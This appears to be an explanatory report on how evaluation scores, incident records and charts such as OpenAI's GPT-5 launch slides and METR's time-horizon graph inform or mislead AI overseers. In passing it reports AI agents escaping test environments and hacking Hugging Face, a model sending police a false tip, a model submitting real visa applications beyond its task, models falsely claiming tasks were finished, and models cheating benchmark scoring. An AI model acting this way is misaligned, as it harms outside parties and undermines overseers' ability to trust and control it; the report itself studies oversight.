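# Visualising AI evaluation results and incident records for oversight staff

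## Who oversees AI systems and what data they are shown

AI oversight means monitoring how an AI system behaves and intervening when it causes harm or seems likely to. Much of this work falls to people who neither build nor test such systems, including regulators' staff, policy officials, auditors, company directors and the supervisors of people who use an AI tool every day. Specialists give them two kinds of data: evaluation results, which are scores or findings from testing a system under set conditions, and incident records, which are structured accounts of events in which a system caused harm or nearly did. There is far too much of both to read in full, so overseers usually see a display, such as a bar chart, a letter grade, a map of dots, a yearly count or a page of summary text. Their judgement therefore depends partly on what whoever made the display chose to include and leave out.

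### The overseers and their decisions

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity meant to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. Its framework, which grew out of a 2025 seminar drawing on computer science, psychology, philosophy and law, divides oversight into monitoring and intervening. Monitoring means checking what the system does, output by output or in aggregate, against a standard such as a performance threshold or a legal rule. Intervening can mean correcting one output, halting a process, escalating a case or ordering the system's retraining. To intervene, according to the paper, an overseer needs both the understanding to recognise that something is wrong and the control to change it. Better charts help only with the understanding. Gaube and colleagues warn that people who are responsible for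 preventing harm but lack the power to do so provide an illusion of human control, and an attractive dashboard could presumably strengthen that illusion.

They also distinguish types of oversight by pace, using a hospital as one example. A radiologist who corrects an AI-written report on one patient works in real time. A system designer who watches for a slow decline in performance over many tasks, and eventually retrains the system, does what they call systemic oversight. A compliance officer who orders retraining based on patient reports is enforcing rules and contracts. The radiologist looks at single outputs and may never need a chart of them. Longer-term oversight often uses data accumulated over days or weeks, which are hard to review without some kind of display.

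"Overseer" has a narrower meaning here than in that framework. It means a person who is responsible for judging or acting on an AI system's behaviour but is not a specialist in evaluating it. This definition excludes the system designer, because she can work with the test data directly, but includes the compliance officer and the senior radiologist who audits colleagues' diagnoses. The radiologist knows a great deal about haemorrhages but perhaps little about how the error rate on the screen was calculated.

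These people mostly make three kinds of decision. The most familiar is whether to approve or restrict a system, as when a city considers buying a chatbot or a hospital considers withdrawing a scanning tool. AI companies face the same decision much earlier. On 16 October 2026, three US agencies published voluntary practices that, according to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, advise companies to assess the risks before each training run, evaluation or deployment, and to start or resume only when the leadership is satisfied. The leaders of a large company are unlikely to make that judgement by reading test transcripts.

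An overseer may also have to decide whether to investigate an event. In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its Claude models had attacked three organisations during tests. In October the European Commission asked both companies for details, including whether the breaches had affected organisations in the EU. In early December Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that formal proceedings could follow that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

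Oversight bodies also have to decide which companies, systems or kinds of harm deserve a small staff's time. The Commission's AI Office, which supervises the developers of large general-purpose models, had to choose which companies to contact when it sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, one set of requests concerned safety and security and went to developers of some of the most advanced models, while another went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

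The three decisions require different things from a display. To approve a system, the overseer needs to know whether it meets the required standard, so its weakest result can matter more than its average. An investigator needs drill-down, the ability to move from a summary to the evidence behind it. Setting priorities involves comparing many systems or events at once, so the figures must be comparable. A single letter grade may work well for sorting forty systems into a queue but give an investigator no way to reach the evidence.

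### Evaluation results

Many evaluation results come from benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule. One for dangerous requests might consist of 200 written requests for harmful help, with a point for each request that the system declines; a system that declines 180 of them scores 90 per cent. Because the items and the rule stay the same, an evaluator can put several systems through the benchmark and compare them. Here is an invented table of three models on four such tests, with scores in per cent and higher scores better. (Hidden instructions are commands that an attacker plants in a document which the system will read.)

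| Model | Correct factual answers | Refusal of dangerous requests | Resistance to hidden instructions | Equal treatment of job applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 92 | 90 | 88 | 50 |
| B | 78 | 76 | 75 | 75 |
| C | 70 | 95 | 60 | 83 |

An official who wants one number for each model needs a rule for combining its four scores, called an aggregation rule. The plain average puts A first with 80, ahead of C with 77 and B with 76. Taking each model's lowest score puts B first with 75, followed by C with 60 and A with 50. If the official cares most about dangerous requests and equal treatment and counts those two tests double, C comes first with 81, against about 77 for A and 76 for B.

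Each model therefore comes first under one of the rules, even though the test answers are the same. An official who sees only the final ranking is adopting someone else's opinion about what matters, perhaps without realising it.

The individual scores also need careful interpretation. Model A's score of 50 for equal treatment could mean that it often disadvantages real applicants, or that it fails half of a small set of contrived cases. Readers would need the test items and the scoring rule to tell which is true, and the table includes neither.

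### Incident records

An incident record looks quite different. This one is also invented:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Date | 14 March 2026 |
| System | Chatbot with which a city housing office answers tenants' questions |
| Harm | 38 tenants received a wrong deadline for appeals against eviction; two of them missed the real one |
| Severity | 3 on a scale from 1 to 5 |
| Source | Article in a local newspaper |

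An incident record contains few numbers, and several fields that look factual depend on someone's judgement. Severity is the clearest example, since one person might rate an incident 3 after reading an article about it and a colleague might rate it 4.

The date of an incident can be uncertain. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes how a model that Anthropic was testing sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected the incident in late September, and the police heard of it in early October. On a chart of incidents by month, it could appear in any of those three months.

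The harm field raises a harder problem, because a database that admits only events with a harm to describe might leave out events like the following. Another of Anthropic's models was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. The copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August 2026. The department processed none of them and said that nobody had compromised its systems. Yet the event closely resembles a control incident as defined in the October practices by the standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA. In a control incident, an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and so compromises the limits its operator had set. The definition does not require effects outside the company. The three agencies also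 define a near-miss as an event that did not become a control incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. The number of incidents on a chart therefore depends a good deal on the definition its makers used.

Not every record begins as an official report. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from a workshop in May, describes incident reporting as a formal notification to a designated public authority. The housing record above, however, started with a journalist, and the city may never have notified anyone.

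### Why the raw data are unreadable at scale

Twelve scores are easy to take in, but a table of 40 models and 50 tests has 2,000 cells, and if each test has 200 items, those cells summarise 400,000 answers. Tests of agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, produce far longer material than single answers. According to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, Anthropic reviewed more than 140,000 of its own evaluation runs after the attack on Hugging Face and found three incidents. At one minute per run, that review would take one person about 2,300 hours, more than a year of full-time work. One minute would also cover little of a long record. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 separate actions from the single attack on its systems.

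Incident records are short and quick to read individually, but the useful information lies mostly in the relations between them. Hoefer lists what a body of reports could show over time: which failures of control recur, which safeguards catch them, and which events look alarming in testing but rarely lead towards harm. No single record shows these patterns, so somebody has to sort the records into categories, count them and chart the results. The chart can cover only those incidents that someone noticed and wrote down.

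### The duties that bring such data to officials

The main AI law in the European Union is the AI Act. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems. The National Law Review reports that the regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026 and moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those for employment, credit assessment and law enforcement, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI inside products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the date moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028, a change also listed in the *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank. The postponed duties include Article 14, which requires people to oversee every high-risk system, so the best-known legal requirement for human oversight is not yet in force.

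The rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, and the AI Office has had power to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents from developers and, where those are insufficient, evaluate a model itself. Developers of the most powerful models must also report serious incidents to the Office without undue delay, but lawyers dispute what counts as serious. OpenAI notified the Office of the Hugging Face attack. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, holds that the attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, think the definition arguably did not cover the attack, since nobody died and no critical infrastructure failed.

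In the United States, incident reporting duties come largely from state law. California's SB 53 gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 shorten the 15 days to 72 hours from the beginning of 2027 and define an incident in essentially the same way. The definition is narrow. In Fischer and Presta's reading, no escape of an AI agent has yet clearly met it, and *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a brief from the research organisation GovAI, notes that Californian officials put the Hugging Face attack below their mandatory reporting threshold. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, could change the states' role. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) explains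 that the bill would bar new obligations on developers in auditing and incident reporting, though one of its sponsors now wants stricter state laws to stand.

No federal statute clearly requires companies to report such incidents. Instead, there is a looser accord, which six AI companies signed with President Trump at the end of September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary and covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the signatories have since agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to aim for a first review by an independent board committee by 31 January 2027. If they keep to those dates, their auditors and directors will soon need displays of this kind.

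In October the White House's AI task force also declared that companies must disclose incidents as a matter of national security. Aydogan (2026) notes in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* that the statement named no penalties or means of enforcement. Much of what officials know about such incidents therefore still depends on what companies, victims and outside researchers choose to publish.

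### What it means to understand a display

Visualisation literacy is the ability to read a chart, map or other graphic correctly and to draw only the conclusions it supports. It includes simple checks, such as where an axis starts, and the harder skill of recognising what cannot be learned from a display. Studies test this ability by having particular readers use a particular display, so a wrong answer may be due to the reader or the display.

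Studies of displays also use "understanding" to refer to different measures. Suppose a researcher shows a hundred officials a bar chart of the average scores of models A, B and C. She can measure their comprehension by asking questions with right answers. "Which model has the highest average?" is easy. "Does any model score below 55 on one of the tests?" is harder, because the right answer is that the chart does not show it.

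She can instead ask the officials to rate how well they understood the chart. This self-reported understanding is easy to collect, but an official who never suspected that A had a score of 50 has no reason to give a low rating. She can also ask whether they would rather have the bars or the full table. Their preference may predict which they will use at work, but it is weak evidence of what they will get right.

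The researcher can also ask officials to decide whether to approve a model, under a rule such as that no model scoring below 55 on any test may go into service. Officials with the bar chart might read every bar correctly, feel confident, like the chart, and wrongly approve A, while officials who find the full table tedious might correctly reject it. This tests the quality of decisions, which is what oversight is for. It is the hardest of the four to study because the researcher needs an independent standard for the right decision. That standard can be a rule fixed in advance, as here, or the verdict of specialists who have seen all the data, but real cases often have neither.

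The sections that follow sort the evidence on each display by these four measures: measured comprehension, self-reported understanding, preference and quality of decision.

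## Bars that did not match their numbers in OpenAI's GPT-5 launch

Even specialists can make mistakes when drawing a bar chart of benchmark scores, one of the simplest displays an overseer will see. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI introduced GPT-5, its new flagship model, in a livestream. The slides compared GPT-5 with older OpenAI models, including o3 and GPT-4o, and on two slides some bars did not match the numbers printed on them.

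### The coding slide and the deception slide

The coding slide showed scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems. For each problem, a model receives code and a description of a fault, and must write a fix. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's performance charts in the GPT-5 launch video are such a mess* reports scores of 74.9 per cent for GPT-5, 69.1 for o3 and 30.8 for GPT-4o, with the bars for o3 and GPT-4o at the same height. FlowingData's *OpenAI botches the charts in GPT-5 introduction* (2025) points out that o3's bar should have been more than twice as tall as GPT-4o's. The slide also showed a second score for GPT-5, of 52.8. According to Futurism's *Off the Charts*, the bar for that score was nearly twice as tall as o3's, although o3 scored 16 points more.

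The other slide compared deception rates, where lower is better. OpenAI calls a response deceptive when it misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions, for example by claiming that a task is finished when it is not. OpenAI gave the models coding tasks with an obstacle they could not remove, such as missing network access, and measured the share of responses that were deceptive. The printed rates were 50 per cent for GPT-5 and 47.4 per cent for o3, but o3's bar was about three times as tall as GPT-5's.

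This time the bars were right and one of the numbers was wrong. OpenAI later gave GPT-5's rate as 16.5 per cent on its website. The other rate, 47.4 per cent, is 2.9 times as high, which fits the bars in the video. The *GPT-5* system card, OpenAI's technical document on how it tested the model, gives the same two rates rounded to 0.17 and 0.47.

| Slide | Model | Printed score (%) | Height of the bar | Correct score (%) |
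|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | GPT-4o | 30.8 | Same as o3's | 30.8 |
| Coding | o3 | 69.1 | Same as GPT-4o's | 69.1 |
| Coding | GPT-5 (lower score) | 52.8 | Nearly twice o3's | 52.8 |
| Deception | GPT-5 | 50.0 | About a third of o3's | 16.5 |
| Deception | o3 | 47.4 | About three times GPT-5's | 47.4 |

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised for the charts online. In a Reddit comment quoted in Tech.co's *OpenAI Apologizes for ‘Mega Chart Screwup’ from GPT-5 Launch*, he said that one slide had accurate numbers but wrong bars, and another had wrong numbers. VentureBeat's *OpenAI returns old models to ChatGPT* reports his explanation that tired people working late had made mistakes. He added that the accompanying blog post and system card were accurate. Some commentators suspected that GPT-5 itself had drawn the charts, but OpenAI had not confirmed this when Futurism wrote about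 it.

The coding bars made GPT-5 look better than it was, whereas the printed deception rate made it look three times worse. Errors in opposite directions are more consistent with carelessness than with a plan to mislead.

### Bar length and the lie factor

The length of each bar in a bar chart represents a value, and readers expect a bar twice as tall to stand for a value twice as large. *Truncating the Y-Axis*, by Correll, Bertini and Franconeri, explains that this convention breaks when the axis does not start at zero. In experiments by Cleveland and McGill, which Long and Kay (2024) describe, people estimated the ratio of two bars more accurately when the bars shared a baseline.

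Edward Tufte, a statistician who writes about graphics, turned this into a general principle. As *A Lie Reveals the Truth* (2019) puts it, the proportions in a graphic should match the proportions in the data. Tufte's lie factor measures how far a chart departs from that:

lie factor = size of the effect in the drawing ÷ size of the effect in the data

A faithful chart has a lie factor of 1. Suppose two models score 70 and 75 on a benchmark and the axis starts at 60. The bars are then 10 and 15 units tall, so the second is 50 per cent taller, but the second score is only about 7.1 per cent higher (5 ÷ 70). Dividing 50 per cent by 7.1 per cent gives a lie factor of about 7.

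On a truncated axis, meaning one that starts above zero, the factor for any two bars depends only on the lower score and where the axis starts. Call the lower score *a*, the higher score *b* and the start of the axis *s*. The effect in the drawing is (*b* − *a*) ÷ (*a* − *s*), and the effect in the data is (*b* − *a*) ÷ *a*. Dividing the first by the second gives *a* ÷ (*a* − *s*), which in the example is 70 ÷ 10, or 7. Starting the axis closer to the lower score increases the factor, so an axis starting at 65 would give 14.

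Correll and colleagues reproduce an extreme case, a Fox News chart that plots tax rates of 35 and 39.6 per cent on an axis starting at 34. The second bar is about six times as tall as the first, although the second rate is only 1.13 times as high. The shortcut gives a lie factor of 35.

On the GPT-5 coding slide, the score rises by 124 per cent from GPT-4o to o3, but the bars are the same height, so the factor is 0. From o3 to GPT-5's lower score, the value falls by 24 per cent while the bar nearly doubles in height. The factor here is about −4, and it is negative because the drawing reverses the result. Truncating the axis could not produce these bars, and neither could a logarithmic axis, on which equal steps multiply the value by the same amount. Both change the apparent size of differences but not the order of the bars.

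### Experiments on distorted axes

Most experiments test charts whose bars or lines follow the axis but whose axis misleads, a subtler fault than OpenAI's. *How Deceptive are Deceptive Visualizations?* (Pandey, Rall and colleagues, 2015) used pairs of charts, one distorted and one faithful, to test truncated axes, inverted axes (with high values at the bottom), stretched line charts and areas that stood for quantities. Participants who saw a bar chart with a truncated axis rated the difference between the values as greater than those who saw the faithful version. Stretching a line chart had the largest effect, according to a student commentary of the same title from CMS.633. The student suggests that readers can imagine a full axis more easily than a line chart in its proper shape.

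The study distinguishes between charts that exaggerate or understate a message and charts that reverse it. An inverted axis can make a rise look like a fall, which is a worse mistake for an overseer than overestimating a rise. The definition of a deceptive chart that Pandey and colleagues used (quoted in Ezera, 2016) does not require intent to deceive, so it would also cover OpenAI's slides.

Training and expertise seem to give readers only limited protection against truncated bar charts. Across five studies in *Truncating Bar Graphs Persistently Misleads Viewers*, Yang, Restrepo and Stanley (2019) found that 83.5 per cent of participants saw differences as larger when the axis was truncated. The effect persisted after participants had been taught about truncation, and their graph literacy did not predict its size. Even PhD students were susceptible, though without a warning, those in quantitative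 fields were slightly more resistant than those in the humanities. In the published version, Yang, Restrepo and colleagues (2021) report that a thorough warning just before the task reduced the effect but did not remove it.

Designers have tried putting the warning into the chart, for example with a visible break in the axis or bars that fade out at the bottom. Correll and colleagues tested both in experiments with people recruited online, who rated how severe or important the differences in a chart were on a five-point scale. Truncation raised the ratings even when the chart clearly signalled it, for line charts as well as bar charts.

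They do not conclude that every axis should start at zero. A chart of average global temperature that starts at zero degrees Fahrenheit makes a century of warming almost invisible. They also cite experiments by Witt in which participants sorted differences by size most accurately when the axis covered about one and a half standard deviations (a measure of how widely data spread). So an overseer has to know how big a difference must be to matter, which the shape of the chart cannot show.

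Long and Kay, by contrast, found that truncation had little or no effect on how well people compared bars or estimated the differences between them. The studies may conflict less than they appear to, because their tasks differed. Long and Kay tested comprehension with tasks that had right answers, while Pandey's and Correll's teams mostly collected ratings of how large or important a difference seemed. Someone can read both values correctly and still feel that the gap is large. That feeling could affect which of several systems an official looks at first, but these experiments did not test such decisions.

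### Whether the printed numbers correct the picture

OpenAI printed numbers on its bars, so careful readers could go by those instead of the bar heights. On the coding slide, this arguably made the faulty drawing less harmful. The numbers were correct, and viewers noticed the same day that the bars contradicted them. Without the labels, nobody could have spotted the error from the slide alone.

The argument fails for the deception slide because the error was in a number. FlowingData faulted the bar for 50.0 for being shorter than the bar for 47.4. Tech.co wrote that the graphs made the model look better at avoiding deception than it really was, although the printed rate had made it look worse. Both assumed that the number was right and the bar was wrong, as most people probably would. A reader who sees that a bar does not match its label knows that one of them is wrong, but needs another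 source to find out which, in this case the system card or the corrected chart.

Correct numbers may not be enough either. Correll and colleagues also asked participants simple questions about the data, such as whether the first or the last value was larger, and excluded those who did very badly. Truncation still affected the ratings of the remaining participants, most of whom could read the order of the values. Many readers also never read the numbers. In Leiden University's *Misleading bar and pie charts* (2022), the science communication researcher Winnifred Wijnker says that people often do not take the time to look at a graph properly, because it gives them a picture at a glance.

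*Debunking strategies for misleading bar charts*, by Wijnker, Smeets and colleagues, used a two-survey experiment to compare four ways of correcting bar charts with manipulated axes. All four helped, and showing people an accurate version of the chart helped most, although the benefit had shrunk after a week. OpenAI published accurate versions on its website, but PC Gamer found that the launch video was still on YouTube with the original slides. People who saw only the video would not have seen the correction.

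### Accurate bars and selective comparisons

A chart whose bars all match their numbers (a lie factor of 1) can still mislead, because whoever made it also chose what to compare. The corrected GPT-5 results illustrate this well, particularly because OpenAI disclosed many of its choices in the notes.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) states that all the SWE-bench scores come from 477 of the 500 problems. *Introducing GPT-5 for developers* (2025) lists the 23 missing problems and says that their solutions did not run reliably on OpenAI's computers. PC Gamer reports that some observers suspected another motive for leaving them out, because GPT-5's score of 74.9 per cent narrowly beat the 74.5 per cent of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1.

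The suspicion is unproven, but the omission could matter. GPT-5's score of 74.9 per cent on 477 problems means it solved about 357. Its score on the full set would have been about 71.5 per cent if it had failed all 23 omitted problems, and about 76 per cent if it had solved them all. Claude's score lies between the two, so the published figures cannot establish which model was ahead on the full benchmark. The comparison with o3 is more reliable because OpenAI used the same 477 problems for both models.

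However, OpenAI tested the two models under different conditions. It gave GPT-5 a short extra instruction to check its solutions thoroughly, and says that the same instruction did not help o3. Letting each model perform at its best is reasonable, but the 5.8-point gap then reflects both the model and its instructions, and an agency that uses GPT-5 without the instruction might see a smaller gap. OpenAI also ran its models at a high setting for "reasoning effort", roughly how long a model works on a problem before answering, and describes that setting as the upper bound of what users might experience. Developers sometimes publish scores without such details, so readers cannot take these differences into account.

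OpenAI also chose which results to feature. Its post for developers repeatedly mentions GPT-5's score of 96.7 per cent on the telecom part of τ2-bench, a test in which models use software tools to serve customers. On that part, o3 scored 58.2. On the airline part, o3 beat GPT-5 by 64.8 to 62.6, but that result appears only in a table near the end. The table is accurate, and an overseer who reads that far will find the weaker result. A chart of the telecom scores alone would also be accurate, but it would not show that the airline scores existed.

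The detailed tables in that post cover eight models, all OpenAI's. They are useful to a customer deciding whether to upgrade from o3, but a public body choosing between suppliers would also need results for other companies' models tested under the same conditions.

Choosing to chart scores or errors can also change how large an improvement looks. On Aider polyglot, a test of editing code, OpenAI's table gives GPT-5 88.0 per cent and o3 79.6. GPT-5's score is about 11 per cent higher, but its error rate is about 41 per cent lower, at 12.0 per cent, down from 20.4. OpenAI's text featured the error rate and put the reduction at a third. Charts of the scores and of the errors could both start at zero and draw every bar correctly, yet the improvement would look far larger in the chart of errors. Which chart is more useful depends on the decision, but an overseer who has to estimate how many faulty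 changes will need repair probably needs the error rate.

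## METR's time-horizon chart and how it was misread

An accurate chart can also mislead if readers misunderstand what its axis measures. The best-known case in AI is a chart by METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests leading AI models. The chart has one dot for each model. Newer models are further to the right, models that can do longer tasks are higher up, and the dots climb steeply.

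The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* reports that AI researchers and Wall Street investors study the chart intensely, and that AI companies compete for the highest dot on it. METR's tests do not measure how many jobs AI can replace, but the same article, which The Star (2026) also printed, reports that some chief executives have radically changed their companies' strategies because AI might eventually replace whole departments.

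### How METR produces a dot

METR starts with tasks that a computer can mark, most of them in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the METR web page that hosts the chart, METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks as quickly as they can. METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of their successful times. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours (the square root of 1 × 4), while the ordinary average is two and a half. For tasks without reliable human times, METR uses experts' estimates or the times of people who were checking the task.

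Then METR gives each AI model tools and has it attempt every task six times, about 1,000 runs in all. Reviewers look for runs in which the model cheated, for instance by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the work, and rescore them where necessary. The height of the dot therefore depends partly on what the reviewers count as cheating.

Models usually succeed at short tasks and fail at long ones. METR summarises this pattern by fitting a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the task's length. The 50 per cent time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. As a formula:

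ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) = *β* × log₂(*h* ÷ *t*)

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the length of the task in human time, *h* is the 50 per cent horizon and *β* is the slope. The left side is called the log-odds, and it is zero when success and failure are equally likely. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives an average slope of roughly 0.6, so halving the length of a task adds about 0.6 to the log-odds. For an invented model with a horizon of two hours and that slope, the formula gives these chances:

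| Length of task for a human | Log-odds | Predicted success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1.8 | 86 |
| 30 minutes | 1.2 | 77 |
| 1 hour | 0.6 | 65 |
| 2 hours | 0 | 50 |
| 4 hours | −0.6 | 35 |
| 8 hours | −1.2 | 23 |

METR also publishes an 80 per cent horizon. A success rate of 80 per cent means odds of 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is about 1.39. Dividing that by 0.6 gives about 2.3, so the task has to be 2.3 doublings shorter than two hours, or about a fifth as long. The model's 80 per cent horizon is therefore about 24 minutes.

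Finally, METR plots the horizon against the model's release date. The best-known version of the chart has a logarithmic vertical axis, so the step from one hour to two is as tall as the step from eight hours to sixteen, and steady doubling makes a straight line. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists some of the values: about 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026.

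A dot shows only one point of the curve. It leaves out the slope, so readers cannot work out how often the model fails at easier tasks. It also leaves out which tasks the model failed, and a 50 per cent success rate can include some tasks the model always completes and others it always fails. When METR gave GPT-5 tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, the model always succeeded at about a third of them, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A department whose work resembles the tasks GPT-5 always fails would get little use from it, whatever its average success rate.

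### What readers thought the hours meant

In February 2026 an MIT Technology Review article called METR's chart "the most misunderstood graph in AI". METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) recommended the article as particularly nuanced. According to the journalist Derek Thompson, Sydney Von Arx of METR told the magazine's Grace Huckins that people were reading too much into the graph in several ways.

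The hours on METR's time-horizon chart are the time people take to complete a task, which METR uses as a measure of the task's difficulty. When AI agents complete a task, they are typically several times faster than people, so a model with a two-hour horizon might finish a two-hour task in well under an hour. Many people think the horizon is how long an AI system can work by itself. The investment newsletter Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, for example, presented the chart as showing how long AI can keep working before it starts making mistakes. The name "time horizon" and an axis in hours both make this misreading easy.

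Specialists can also describe the horizon imprecisely. The research organisation Epoch AI republishes METR's figures on a page called *METR Time Horizons*, which describes the horizon as based on the longest task the model can complete. Under METR's definition, however, the invented model with a two-hour horizon would still complete about a third of four-hour tasks.

Time horizons vary greatly with the kind of work, which the chart's axis doesn't show, so it is another mistake to think that a two-hour horizon covers all the intellectual work a person can do in two hours. In a note for METR, one of the original paper's main authors said that horizons in mathematics were fairly similar to those for software, but horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter.

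The people who set METR's human times were new to each task, and METR compares them to a new hire or a freelance contractor. Someone who already knows the project might do the same work much faster, so an eight-hour horizon does not mean that AI can do an experienced employee's working day. Most jobs also involve dealing with other people and have results that no computer can score. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* found that many readers took METR's original 2025 study as confirmation that AI would be able to replace most workers within five years.

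The third misreading that METR answers, that any task shorter than the horizon is safe to delegate, is potentially the most dangerous for an overseer. A single dot at two hours looks like a limit below which the model succeeds and above which it fails. The invented model fails at 35 per cent of one-hour tasks and 14 per cent of fifteen-minute ones. METR points out in its note that some tasks need a success rate of 98 per cent or more to be worth automating, particularly if mistakes are costly or hard to spot. If the curve in the table held that far, the model would reach 98 per cent only on tasks that take a person about 80 seconds or less.

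That last figure is only a calculation, because METR does not have the data to measure such high reliability. According to the note, measuring a 99 per cent horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks for each range of lengths, and almost no errors in the tasks. If 2 per cent of the tasks were broken, no model could score above 98 per cent, and METR would have to report a 99 per cent horizon of zero for every model.

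News reports have also treated a doubled horizon as a doubling of ability. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) said that AI was getting "twice as good" roughly every seven months. In its note, METR rejects the related idea that doubling the horizon doubles how much work can be automated. A better model may need help half as often, but its failures will probably be more complicated and take people longer to fix.

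### How much one dot can tell an overseer

METR originally estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR calculated the interval by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing random samples from its data and recalculating the horizon for each one. In 2.5 per cent of samples, the result was below the interval because the sample happened to contain harder tasks. According to METR's note, it was unclear whether the true horizon was three and a half hours or six and a half.

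The top of that interval is about 11 times the bottom, or three and a half doublings. METR's long-run trend is one doubling every six or seven months, so the interval covers nearly two years of progress. The logarithmic axis also makes the interval look more symmetrical than it is. In hours, the part above the estimate is about five times as long as the part below, but on the chart it is only about one and a half times as tall.

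Claude Opus 4.6 had a similarly wide interval. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an estimate of about 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, says she does not take the 12 hours literally. METR has few very long tasks, and it had to guess how long a person would need for them more often than for shorter tasks. Lee explains that Opus 4.6 also solved some of the hardest tasks, which left METR with little evidence of where the model's abilities end.

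In May 2026 METR reported a time horizon of "at least 16 hours" for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and added a notice to the chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. This is a lower bound, so an overseer should not read the model's dot as an estimate or measure its distance from the next dot. Adding longer tasks is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take more than 3,200 hours of specialists' time and could easily cost over a million dollars.

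The published intervals leave out some uncertainty because METR treats the human times as exact. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, found that including this uncertainty made the intervals 14 per cent wider. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. If all the human times were wrong in the same direction by as much as individual people differ, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3.

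An official who sees the dot for Opus 4.6 at 12 hours can be fairly confident that the model handles much longer software tasks than o1 did in late 2024, since even the bottom of its interval is about eight times o1's 40 minutes. But she cannot tell whether it is twice as good as the model just before it. METR notes that comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than the separate intervals suggest, because the same tasks tend to be hard for different models, but it still makes little sense to care whether a model is 10 or 20 per cent above the previous best.

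### Experiments on logarithmic axes

During the COVID-19 pandemic, many newspapers charted deaths on a logarithmic axis, the kind METR uses. Romano, Sotis and colleagues tested how well people understood such charts in *The Scale of COVID-19 Graphs Affects Understanding, Attitudes, and Policy Preferences* (2020). They showed about 2,000 people in the United States the same death figures on either a linear or a logarithmic axis, and asked which of two periods had more deaths. About 84 per cent of those with the linear chart answered correctly, but only about 41 per cent of those with the logarithmic one did. The two groups also made different predictions and preferred different policies.

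Readers can make the same mistake with the METR chart. The horizon rose from 4 to 40 minutes between GPT-4 and o1, and from 3 to 12 hours between GPT-5 and Opus 4.6. The earlier rise looks taller on the chart's logarithmic axis because it is a tenfold increase and the later one is fourfold, but the earlier rise added only 36 minutes, while the later one added nine hours. A reader who treats the axis as linear would wrongly conclude that the horizon grew by more hours in the earlier period.

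Even trained scientists often misread logarithmic axes. *Logarithmic Scales in Ecological Data Presentation May Cause Misinterpretation* (Menge and colleagues, 2018) reports on 988 responses from members of the Ecological Society of America who were asked to interpret graphs. On the overall measure, 93 per cent of those who saw linear axes interpreted the graphs correctly, compared with 56 per cent of those who saw two logarithmic axes. METR's chart has only one logarithmic axis, so it may be easier to read, but the survey's respondents were professional scientists.

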